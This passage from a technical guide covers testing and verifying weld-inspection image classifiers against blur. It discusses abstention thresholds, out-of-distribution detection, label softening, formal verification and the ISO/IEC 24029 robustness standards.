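With a confidence threshold, the system answers UNKNOWN whenever the classifier isn't confident enough. The threshold can be based on the contest's costs, which make UNKNOWN the answer with the lowest expected cost when the chance of a defect is between about 0.66% and 41%. This only works if the classifier's probabilities are close to the real chances.

Chen and Zeng, in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, tested the idea on the contest's photographs and presented the results at a 2026 conference. Their test set had 4,452 sound and 100 defective welds. They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, and again with extra weight on the rare defects. Ordinary training found about 50% of the defects and weighted training about 91%, but the weighted network's probabilities were less accurate. The table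 shows the average cost per weld:

| Rule for choosing the answer | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| More probable class, no UNKNOWN | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| Lowest expected cost | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Conformal, one limit for both classes | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Conformal, a separate limit for each class | 8.0 | 5.9 |

Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost helped the first network greatly but made the second one worse. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a network's scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities, raised the cost in all eight of the scenarios that Chen and Zeng compared. They suggest that the OK welds, 45 times as numerous, determine the constant.

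Under the conformal rules, the engineer sets a limit for each class using labelled welds that the network did not train on. For each weld in the class, the engineer calculates 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class, then sorts the results from smallest to largest. With n welds in the class and a permitted error rate of α, the limit is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 49 defective welds and α = 10%, that is the 45th. For a new photograph, the system calculates 1 minus the probability of each label and keeps the labels whose results are within their class limits. If exactly one label is left, the system returns it, and otherwise it returns UNKNOWN.

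With a separate limit for each class, this guarantees that at least 90% of defective welds keep the label KO, though some may keep OK as well. The guarantee needs enough defects, and with only 49, α can't go below 2%. It also holds only if the new photographs come from the same source as the labelled ones, and heavy blur breaks that condition.

Chen and Zeng also show that when a system can answer UNKNOWN, low recall for KO does not necessarily mean that it passed most defects as OK. When they raised the cost of UNKNOWN tenfold, the rule with one limit for both classes labelled only 7% of the defects KO for the network with ordinary training. Most of the others must have gone to the operator, because passing all 93 of them as OK would alone have brought the average cost to about 61 per weld, and the actual average was 23. A tester should therefore count false OKs directly.

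None of these rules work for an over-robust classifier, whose confidence hardly falls as the blur increases. Fauzan and Surya measured the same weakness in fog and murky water. At the four poorest levels of visibility, the three models they examined were right only 45% to 50% of the time when their internal confidence was at least 90%. Raising the threshold doesn't help if the classifier is as confident about unrecognisable photographs as it is about sharp ones.

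### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual a photograph is, rather than how confident the classifier is in its answer. It can do this by comparing the network's internal values for that photograph with those for the training photographs.

Contestants in the Renault challenge could return such a score for each image. *How to build your AI component* sets the boundary at 1, and a higher score means that the image is outside the domain. But according to the *FAQ*, the organisers evaluate the scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unusable image scores higher than a random usable one. Suppose three usable photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unusable ones score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The unusable photograph scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Yet all six scores are below 1, so a system that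 used the official boundary would reject none of the photographs. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but the factory still has to find it.

The contest's monitoring score combines two such results, according to the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*:

monitoring score = 0.7 × AUROC on real images + 0.3 × AUROC on synthetic images.

The organisers picked the real unusable images by hand. Some are far too blurred, some have extreme lighting, and in others an object hides the weld. The organisers made the synthetic ones with strong blur, abnormal brightness, colour faults, and noise combined with dead pixels. Both sets also contain normal images, in balanced numbers.

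A combined score like this can hide a complete failure on blur. Suppose a third of the real unusable images and a quarter of the synthetic ones are blurred. A detector that is perfect on everything else but no better than chance on blur would have an AUROC of 0.83 on the real images and 0.88 on the synthetic ones, and a monitoring score of 0.85. The tester should calculate AUROC for blurred images alone.

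Some detectors do much worse than chance on blur. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tested a model called CovariateFlow on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. In one set of results, its AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise at every severity. For Gaussian blur, it was 0.42 at the mildest severity and 0.04 at the strongest, so the model gave heavily blurred pictures more normal scores than sharp ones. This is probably because smooth pictures are easy to predict, and models of this type score predictable pictures as typical. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.96 on the strongest blur but lower it to 0 on noise. A detector that rejects pictures with unusually high or low scores might catch both.

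The published outcome of the Renault contest doesn't show how well its entrants handled blur. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the overall trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. But monitoring has a weight of only 20%, so an entry could reach 85 with 100 on everything else and 25 on monitoring.

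### What a detector should reject

Researchers disagree about whether an out-of-distribution detector should flag blurred images. They call blur a covariate shift because it changes how a picture looks but not what it shows. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the dispute to Generalized ODIN, a 2020 detection method whose evaluation counted every shifted image as out-of-distribution. By that standard, a detector should reject a slightly blurred photograph of a weld even when the weld is clearly visible.

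*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that this contradicts the purpose of machine learning, which is to cope with new conditions. It found that leading detectors rely too heavily on a picture's appearance and easily reject valid images. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) takes the same view and counts damaged pictures as in-distribution. Its example is a blurry picture of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise.

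A third approach, failure detection, accepts the images that the classifier gets right and rejects those it gets wrong. This works badly when defects are rare. On the Foundation's dataset, a classifier that labels every unrecognisable weld OK is correct for 98.6% of them, so failure detection would accept almost all of those photographs.

For weld inspection, the recognition limit resolves most of the dispute. The full-spectrum view is right about blur below the limit, where people can still see the defect and the classifier should still recognize it. Beyond the limit, the image still shows a weld but no longer supports a decision between OK and KO, so the detector should reject it even if the classifier happens to be right. An engineer choosing a detector from a published benchmark should check which definition the benchmark uses, because a detector that scores well under one may score badly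 under another.

### Retraining with UNKNOWN examples

If the gate and the detector reject too many usable photographs or miss too many unusable ones, the next step is to retrain the classifier. The direct method is to blur training photographs beyond the recognition limit and add them as a third class, labelled UNKNOWN. The Foundation's metadata are useful for this because they include human labels for images outside the domain and the intended blur of each synthetic image.

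A sound weld should be labelled OK up to the limit L and UNKNOWN beyond it. A defective weld should be labelled KO for as long as people can see its defect, and a large pit stays visible at much heavier blur than a small one. Labelling a large pit UNKNOWN just because k has passed L would teach the classifier to ignore visible defects.

The training set also needs mildly blurred photographs with their original labels. Without them, the classifier can learn that any blur means UNKNOWN. If every UNKNOWN example comes from a box filter, the classifier may learn to recognise the filter, for example by the lack of noise in the filtered images. The best protection against this is to include real photographs that people couldn't judge among the UNKNOWN examples.

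A sudden switch from KO to UNKNOWN at one kernel size doesn't match what people see, because visibility fades gradually. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, offer an alternative in which the target confidence falls as the picture loses information. If v is the visible share of the picture and p_min is the chance of guessing the class, the target probability of the true class is

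p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^c,

where c sets the shape of the curve. With c = 2 and two classes, the target is 100% for a fully visible picture, 87.5% at half visibility and 50% when nothing is visible.

Liu and colleagues tested this on cropped pictures, where v is simple to calculate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, extreme crops with ordinary labels raised a ResNet-18's error rate by 2.2 percentage points. Softening the targets and giving heavily cropped pictures less weight reduced the error rate from 20.8% to 18.3%. Combined with another training method, softening also more than halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. They did not test blur, but their method directly addresses the cause of over-robustness, which is training on unrecognisable pictures with 100% certain labels.

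Later work shows where the method stops helping. *SAFLEX* (2024) points out that Soft Augmentation needs a new curve for each type of distortion, and proposes learning the softened labels instead. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, derived such curves from human experiments, another network's accuracy and image-similarity measures. For rotation, the curves differed considerably. Softening generally helped when training used one type of alteration, such as noise or erased patches, but the benefit vanished when they mixed many types. With one aggressive curve, average accuracy on damaged TinyImageNet images fell from 31.0% to 26.4%.

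This is a concern for Renault, whose classifier has to cope with changes in blur, light, rotation and position. A cautious engineer would soften the labels only for blur and compare the result with ordinary training on the same images.

For welds, the human experiment can supply the curve, and the removed confidence can go to UNKNOWN. In the invented results, raters found 41% of the defects at k = 17, so a defective weld with that much blur would have a target of 41% KO and 59% UNKNOWN. A sound weld should get 41% OK and 59% UNKNOWN. The raters passed 99% of the sound welds at this blur level, but only because the blur made almost every weld look clean. Using 99% as the target would teach the classifier the error that the engineer is trying to remove.

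### Offering newer models the choice to abstain

Vision-language models can decline to judge an image without retraining if the question includes a suitable option. Fauzan and Surya added the choice "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" to the four possible answers. In thick fog, with a visibility of 7.8 metres, four of the five models chose it 85% to 97% of the time. The wording mattered for one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, which abstained 85% of the time with that option but only 53% with "I don't know". The fifth model, SmolVLM2, chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of the clear photographs, so its abstentions are useless for filtering out unclear images.

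The option to decline barely worked for yes/no questions. At the same visibility, those four models chose it at most 10% of the time and mostly answered "no". This is a bad sign for weld inspection, which also asks a yes/no question.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) tested whether MedGemma, a medical model, abstains when images are degraded by Gaussian blur. The researchers selected images the model had classified correctly and with high certainty, then blurred them in steps. The breaking point was the first step at which the share of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always giving the same answer. At that point, the model still answered for 16.0% of the retina photographs, 86.7% of the radiology questions and 100% of the skin photographs.

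Some of those answers were justified. The breaking point describes the whole group, and only 19.5% of the radiology cases had a wrong answer at that point. The skin photographs are more worrying, because 65% of the answers were wrong and the model never abstained.

The good result for retina photographs was fragile. When Hao and Floresca replaced the photographs with black images, the model always abstained if the option to abstain was listed last, and never if it was listed first or in the middle. A factory using such a model should therefore repeat the test with the options in several orders.

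Models also abstain on the wrong pictures in conditions other than blur. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models with hidden objects and with misleading viewpoints, and no model had both precision and recall above 55% for abstaining in either condition.

### Retesting the corrected system

After any of these changes, the tester repeats the sweep on the complete system, including the gate, with welds that played no part in training or in setting thresholds. The answers should hold up to L and then give way to UNKNOWN. For L = 11, reasonable target curves might look like this:

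| k | Defective: KO | Defective: UNKNOWN | Defective: OK | Sound: OK | Sound: UNKNOWN | Sound: KO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 11 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 13 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| 17 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| 21 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The share of defective welds called OK has to stay at zero, or as close to it as the test can show, at every kernel size. Some KO answers remain beyond L because large defects are still visible. Answers change to UNKNOWN over a few kernel sizes, and this change should begin slightly early rather than late. A system with these results has a stability of only about 5% at k = 21, so scoring the whole stability curve would rank it far below the over-robust classifier it replaced.

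The first rows, which cover sharp photographs, matter as much as the last. If UNKNOWN rises from 2% to 20% on sharp photographs, the system has become safer mainly by giving the operator more work. How much extra work is worthwhile depends on how many defects it catches. Suppose a line produces 10,000 photographs, of which 500 are unrecognisable, and those 500 include 7 defective welds. An over-robust classifier passes all 500. The gates below are invented and differ only in their thresholds.

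| Gate | Unrecognisable photographs caught | Usable photographs rejected | Photographs sent to the operator | Defects still missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 7 |
| Lenient | 90% | 1% | 545 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 98% | 5% | 965 | 0.14 |
| Strict | 99.8% | 20% | 2,399 | 0.014 |

The lenient gate requires about 87 reviews for each defect it catches. Moving to the medium gate requires another 750 reviews per additional defect, and moving from medium to strict requires about 11,400. At the contest's prices, catching a defect is worth roughly 150 reviews, so the lenient gate is the best of the four. The Foundation's rule that a defective weld must never pass as OK would justify the medium gate or even the strict one, though up to a quarter of all photographs would then go back to the operator. Improving the detector or fixing the vibration that blurs the photographs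 improves this trade-off more than any change of threshold.

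## What a sweep proves about untested blur and real cameras

Passing a sweep shows that one version of a classifier, with one way of preparing images, gave acceptable answers for the tested photographs at the tested kernel sizes. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) defines two stronger claims. A classifier is locally safe for an image if its output is acceptable at every permitted setting of a transformation, and globally safe if this is true of every possible image, which no sweep can show. How well the result applies to other welds depends on how many defective welds the tester included.

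A sweep doesn't guarantee even local safety, because the tester may have skipped some kernel sizes, the camera may produce a blur that no box filter matches, and a real blurred photograph differs from a simulated one in more than its blur.

### Trying every kernel size

A classifier that passes at k = 1, 5, 9 and 13 could still fail at k = 7 or 11, because a box filter can reverse fine stripes at one size and not at the next. For a single photograph, the tester can test every skipped size.

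Pei and his co-authors argue that a tester can check every box blur of a photograph, because there are only finitely many. A kernel size is a whole number, and they don't allow a kernel larger than the image. If the shorter side of the image is S pixels, the possible sizes run from 2 to S, which makes S − 1 of them. Once the tester has fixed the treatment of borders, each size produces exactly one blurred image. Running the classifier on all of these images therefore gives a result as certain as a mathematical proof. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for a commercial service whose network is secret.

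There is little reason to skip blur sizes below the recognition limit, because testing them is quick. A 1920 × 1080 photograph has 1,079 possible blur sizes, of which 539 are odd. At the contest's limit of a twelfth of a second per image, the odd sizes take 45 seconds per photograph, or two and a half hours for 200 photographs. If the requirement only runs up to k = 11, five blurred images per photograph are enough.

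Pei and colleagues tested each classifier on ten photographs at the nine blur sizes from 2 to 10, a much smaller range than their argument allows. The table shows the average number of those sizes at which the predicted class changed.

| Network | Sizes with a changed answer, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.0 |
| VGG-16 | 5.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.0 |
| MobileNet | 3.7 |
| VGG-19 | 2.5 |
| Xception | 1.7 |

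Five commercial image-recognition services ranged from 0.5 (Microsoft) to 6.0 (Clarifai). These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and ten photographs are too few to rank the services. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, yet one had twice as many changes as the other. Checking VGG-19 at all nine sizes took 1.4 seconds per photograph.

For one plotted photograph, MobileNet's answer changed at nearly every blur size above 6. If most photographs behaved like this, a coarse sweep would miss little, but finding the exceptions would require testing the sizes it skipped.

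### Putting the blur inside the network

Enumeration stops being practical when the blur has a continuous setting. Take a blend of a sharp photograph x and its box-blurred version, with a strength z between 0 and 1:

x(z) = (1 − z)·x + z·B_k(x).

If the software rounds pixel values to whole numbers, the number of different images is finite but large. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each changes by 10 levels on average as z goes from 0 to 1, there can be about 1.5 million different images. Testing them all would take about 35 hours for a single photograph.

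A verifier is a program that calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, found a simple way to apply one to blur. They describe the blend of the original image and its box-blurred version by a single k × k kernel whose weights depend on z. The centre weight is 1 − z(1 − 1/k²) and every other weight is z/k², so z = 0 leaves the image unchanged and z = 1 gives the ordinary box filter.

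They then put an extra layer in front of the network. Its only input is z, its weights are B_k(x) − x and its constants are x, so its output is exactly x(z). Because the photograph is now part of the network, the verifier has to handle one number instead of thousands of pixels.

This also works for the Renault line, where blurring comes before cropping and resizing. Cropping and the usual resizing methods are linear, so the tester can crop and resize the sharp and fully blurred photographs as in production, then blend the results. The calculation leaves out only the rounding of pixel values.

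*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) explains how a verifier calculates bounds on a network's outputs. PyRAT comes from CEA-List, the institute that developed AIMOS. In its simplest mode, PyRAT replaces each value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. Adding [1, 2] and [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns [−2, 3] into [0, 3].

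For example, at the edge between grey levels 30 and 180, a blur with k = 3 changes the two adjacent pixels from 30 to 80 and from 180 to 130, so their values are 30 + 50z and 180 − 50z. Their sum is always 210, so a tiny classifier that answers KO whenever the sum is less than 250 would always answer KO here. But the verifier adds the intervals [30, 80] and [130, 180] and gets [160, 260]. The upper limit is too high because the calculation ignores that one pixel darkens as the other brightens. Since 260 is above 250, the verifier can't yet confirm that the answer is always KO.

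Splitting the range of z solves the problem. For z between 0 and 0.5, the intervals are [30, 55] and [155, 180], and their sum is [185, 235]. The other half gives the same limits. Both sums are below 250, so the answer is KO at every blur strength, including those nobody tested. Splitting works well with one input, but the computation grows quickly with several, since halving each of four inputs produces 16 pieces. Better verifiers also track how values depend on one another.

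PyRAT proves the property, finds that it is false, or returns "unknown". An "unknown" means the limits were too loose, and is not evidence that the classifier fails.

### What verifiers have proved about blur

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to verify classifiers against conditions such as haze, contrast and blur. They proved results only for haze, which mixes every pixel with one fixed colour and so depends linearly on its strength. For blur, they used ordinary tests, which repeatedly halve the range of strengths until they find where the classifier's answer changes, to within 0.002. This method is fast, but it would miss a failure confined to a narrow range of lower strengths. On 30 pictures of speed signs, the verifier found the same haze thresholds as the tests, so the tests evidently missed no such failures there. However, the networks were small,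 and the result may not hold for box blur.

Brückner and Lomuscio proved results for blur itself, on a much larger network. Their ResNet18 has 11.7 million parameters (adjustable weights) and classifies the 32 × 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10. They took 50 pictures that the network classified correctly. The table shows how many of these the verifier proved would stay correctly classified at every blur strength from 0 to the value shown.

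| k | Strength up to 0.2 | Strength up to 0.6 | Strength up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 43 | 32 |
| 5 | 46 | 35 | 22 |
| 7 | 46 | 38 | 14 |
| 9 | 46 | 37 | 10 |

The verifier found a blur strength that produced a wrong answer for each remaining picture, and no case ran out of time. The slowest set in the table took 14,980 seconds, about five minutes per picture, on a server without a graphics processor. The low numbers at k = 9 aren't surprising, because that kernel covers more than a quarter of the picture's width.

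The verification also covered motion blur at four angles. In 45 test cases with handwritten digits and a 9-pixel blur, the verifier proved the classifier robust in 36 cases at one angle and only 13 at another. A factory whose line vibrates mainly in one direction should therefore verify robustness to blur in that direction separately.

A more general proof would cover every kernel of a given size, whatever its weights. Brückner and Lomuscio tried an earlier method that does this by letting each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest in its neighbourhood. It failed to prove the classifier robust on any of the 50 pictures, even for kernels of size 3. The method treats the pixels as independent, so it includes pictures that no single blur could produce.

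The wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) is closer to industrial use. Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, developed the detector for aircraft with infrared cameras. The verified network is small, with 92,481 parameters, and takes two frames of 25 × 25 pixels. A distant fire is almost a single point, which the lens spreads over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The detector must still report the fire for every permitted combination of four numbers: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the spread of the blur, and the fire's brightness. The position can vary by half a pixel either way. The other two ranges are confidential.

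The manufacturer's formula for the blur was too complicated for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate it. They placed this network in front of the detector and ran one case for each of 2,011 backgrounds, with a limit of four hours on one graphics processor.

| Result | Cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 (27%) | 2 hours 14 minutes |
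| Counterexample found | 212 (11%) | 44 seconds |
| Out of time | 1,251 (62%) | 4 hours (the limit) |

The whole run needed roughly 6,200 hours of processor time. The researchers also checked whether the detector's score could fall below its starting value as the fire became brighter. That check has one input instead of four, and the verifier settled each of the 2,011 cases in under five minutes. The two properties differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact. But ResNet18 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the detector, and its one-input blur proofs also took minutes. The number of blur settings seems to affect proof time more than the size of the network does.

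Verifiers now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN, the one used for the wildfire detector, in first place and PyRAT in third. The 3,618 test cases include a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, and the time limit averages 20 minutes per case. Another set has networks of up to 68 million parameters controlled by only five inputs, much like a classifier with a blur layer in front of it. These figures don't show how many cases the tools solved. A proof for a weld classifier with one blur setting looks feasible today, but a factory that lets several settings vary at once can expect many undecided cases.

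Verifiers can also contain faults. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Rounding is a particular difficulty because a proof about exact numbers may fail by a tiny margin on a computer that rounds them. PyRAT can account for rounding, but only when it runs on a CPU.

### Choosing what to prove

A partial-strength blur lays a faint blurred copy over the sharp photograph, which is different from blurring with a smaller kernel. A blend with k = 9 and z = 0.1 has the same variance as a full box blur with k = 3, but a single dark pixel keeps 90% of its contrast in the blend and 11% under the smaller box. Proving that a classifier is stable for k = 9 at all strengths therefore doesn't cover k = 3, 5 or 7, and the tester still has to run those sizes. The mathematics also allows a layer with several inputs that mixes different kernels, but the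 proof is harder.

A more serious mistake is to prove the wrong property. If a network answers OK for every picture, a verifier will easily prove that its output is constant at any blur. Beyond the recognition limit, such a proof would certify a fault as robustness. For example, haze at full strength turns every picture into the same solid colour, which both of DeepCert's convolutional speed-sign networks classify as one particular sign. Accuracy for that sign therefore hardly falls as the haze thickens, and a proof of its stability would be correct but would not show that the networks can still recognise the sign.

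For defective welds, a factory can require that OK not get the highest score at any blur strength. This property doesn't depend on the limit, and the classifier may switch between KO and UNKNOWN at any point because both are acceptable. For sound welds, the required answer must change from OK to UNKNOWN at the limit, with a margin in which either is acceptable.

The limit for a blend needs its own calculation. The 6 × 6-pixel pit from the earlier example starts with a contrast of 60 levels and keeps 4.9 under a full box blur with k = 21. At blend strength z, its contrast is 60(1 − z) + 4.9z. If inspectors need 10 levels of contrast to see the pit, they can still see it up to z = 0.91, although k = 21 is far beyond the limit for an ordinary box blur. Requiring a classifier to answer UNKNOWN at every strength for k = 21 would therefore count correct detections of visible defects as errors.

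### Real cameras

An exhaustive sweep or a proof covers only blur that the mathematical model includes. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software blurs the entire image equally. Real blur can vary along a seam, and real photographs also contain sensor noise and are often compressed.

Blur and lighting are also linked, because a camera that lengthens its exposure in poor light gives vibration more time to smear the picture. An image that moves by one pixel per millisecond smears over 5 pixels in a 5-millisecond exposure, and over 10 if the light halves and the exposure doubles. Pei and colleagues found that combinations of blur, brightness and shifts produced more failures than they would have expected from each change alone. A classifier can therefore pass separate sweeps for blur and brightness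 and still fail in a dim corner of the factory.

The wildfire study offers some evidence that a simulation can match a real sensor. Laboratory measurements confirmed that the error of the manufacturer's blur formula was negligible compared with the sensor's noise. But the formula describes one type of sensor and a point-sized target, and the measurements checked only the blur, not the detector's output. A generic box filter has no such support, and there is reason to expect errors from it because classifiers tested by Müller and colleagues changed rank with the shape of the blur.

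A factory can measure those errors with deliberately blurred photographs:

1. Keep a set of real parts with known defects, including the smallest that matter, and a similar number of sound ones. The same parts can serve for every later test.
2. Mount each part in the production position and take several sharp photographs. If the classifier's answers differ between these, that variation is the baseline.
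3. Turn the lens out of focus in marked steps. Then restore the focus and shake the camera mount at the strengths and in the directions measured on the line.
4. Repeat some of the captures in the darkest and brightest light the line allows, with the camera's automatic settings on.
5. Place a printed black-and-white edge at each end of the seam to measure the blur there.
6. Blur the sharp photographs by the same amount in software, and run both sets through the production system.
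7. Ask people who haven't seen the sharp photographs to judge the real blurred ones, to check the recognition limit.

The printed edge provides the link between the two sets. The differences between neighbouring pixels across the edge trace the shape of the blur, and their spread gives its σ. If the sharp photograph has a σ of σ₀, the matching box filter is

k = √(12(σ² − σ₀²) + 1).

With σ = 3.3 and σ₀ = 1, this gives k = 10.9, so the tester would use 11. If the two ends of the seam give very different values, no single kernel size can match the blur across the photograph. If the camera shook, the tester should measure a horizontal and a vertical edge separately.

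The comparison should be weld by weld. In these invented results, the same 100 defective parts appear in both sets at the same measured blur:

| | Real photograph: KO or UNKNOWN | Real photograph: OK |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: KO or UNKNOWN | 86 | 9 |
| Simulated: OK | 1 | 4 |

The two sets agree for 90 of the 100 parts, but the simulation predicts 5 false OKs while the camera produces 13, and the simulation misses 9 of those 13. If errors in both directions were equally likely, the 10 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 only about 2% of the time. This factory therefore shouldn't use its box-filter sweep to set a safe limit.

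To find the cause, the tester can make the simulation more realistic one step at a time. Noise is a good place to start, because the box filter removes most of it. Restoring a noise level of s requires adding new noise with standard deviation s√(1 − 1/k²), which is 99% of s at k = 9. Compression comes last, as it does in the camera. If one of these steps makes the simulation's false OKs match those from real photographs, the tester can use the improved simulation for much of the routine testing. Otherwise, the tester has to keep testing with real photographs.

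### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series asks for

The standards bodies ISO and IEC cover such tests in a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview and sets no pass mark. According to the contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, it covers field trials and includes blurring and vibration among its example disturbances. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods such as verifiers.

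Part 3 covers statistical tests, including sweeps. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it for comment as the draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, and ISO/IEC has since registered a final draft for approval, so details may have changed. The 2025 draft doesn't prescribe a kernel size or an acceptable failure rate. It requires the organisation to choose and justify its own thresholds before the assessment. The main requirements for a blur test are:

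- Define the conditions in which the system will work, and state whether the test covers those conditions or others outside them.
- Test each disturbance separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations.
- Document how the test images were chosen or made.
- After installation, regularly collect new data from actual use and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

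The draft also describes pairs of normal and abnormal images that differ only in the condition being tested. The deliberately blurred captures provide such pairs. The draft recommends checking again when the installed hardware changes the precision of the network's arithmetic.

Under the draft, a system can achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator, and the organisation can specify an output that should change. An engineer can therefore require a stable output up to the recognition limit and UNKNOWN beyond it.

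In its discussion of uncertainty, the draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness, which would reward a classifier for being confident about images that nobody can recognise. A classifier that gives every unrecognisable weld a 98.6% probability of being OK would look very robust by this measure, because its entropy is 0.07 and the maximum for two classes is 0.69. A factory that follows the draft should apply the measure only to photographs that people can still judge.
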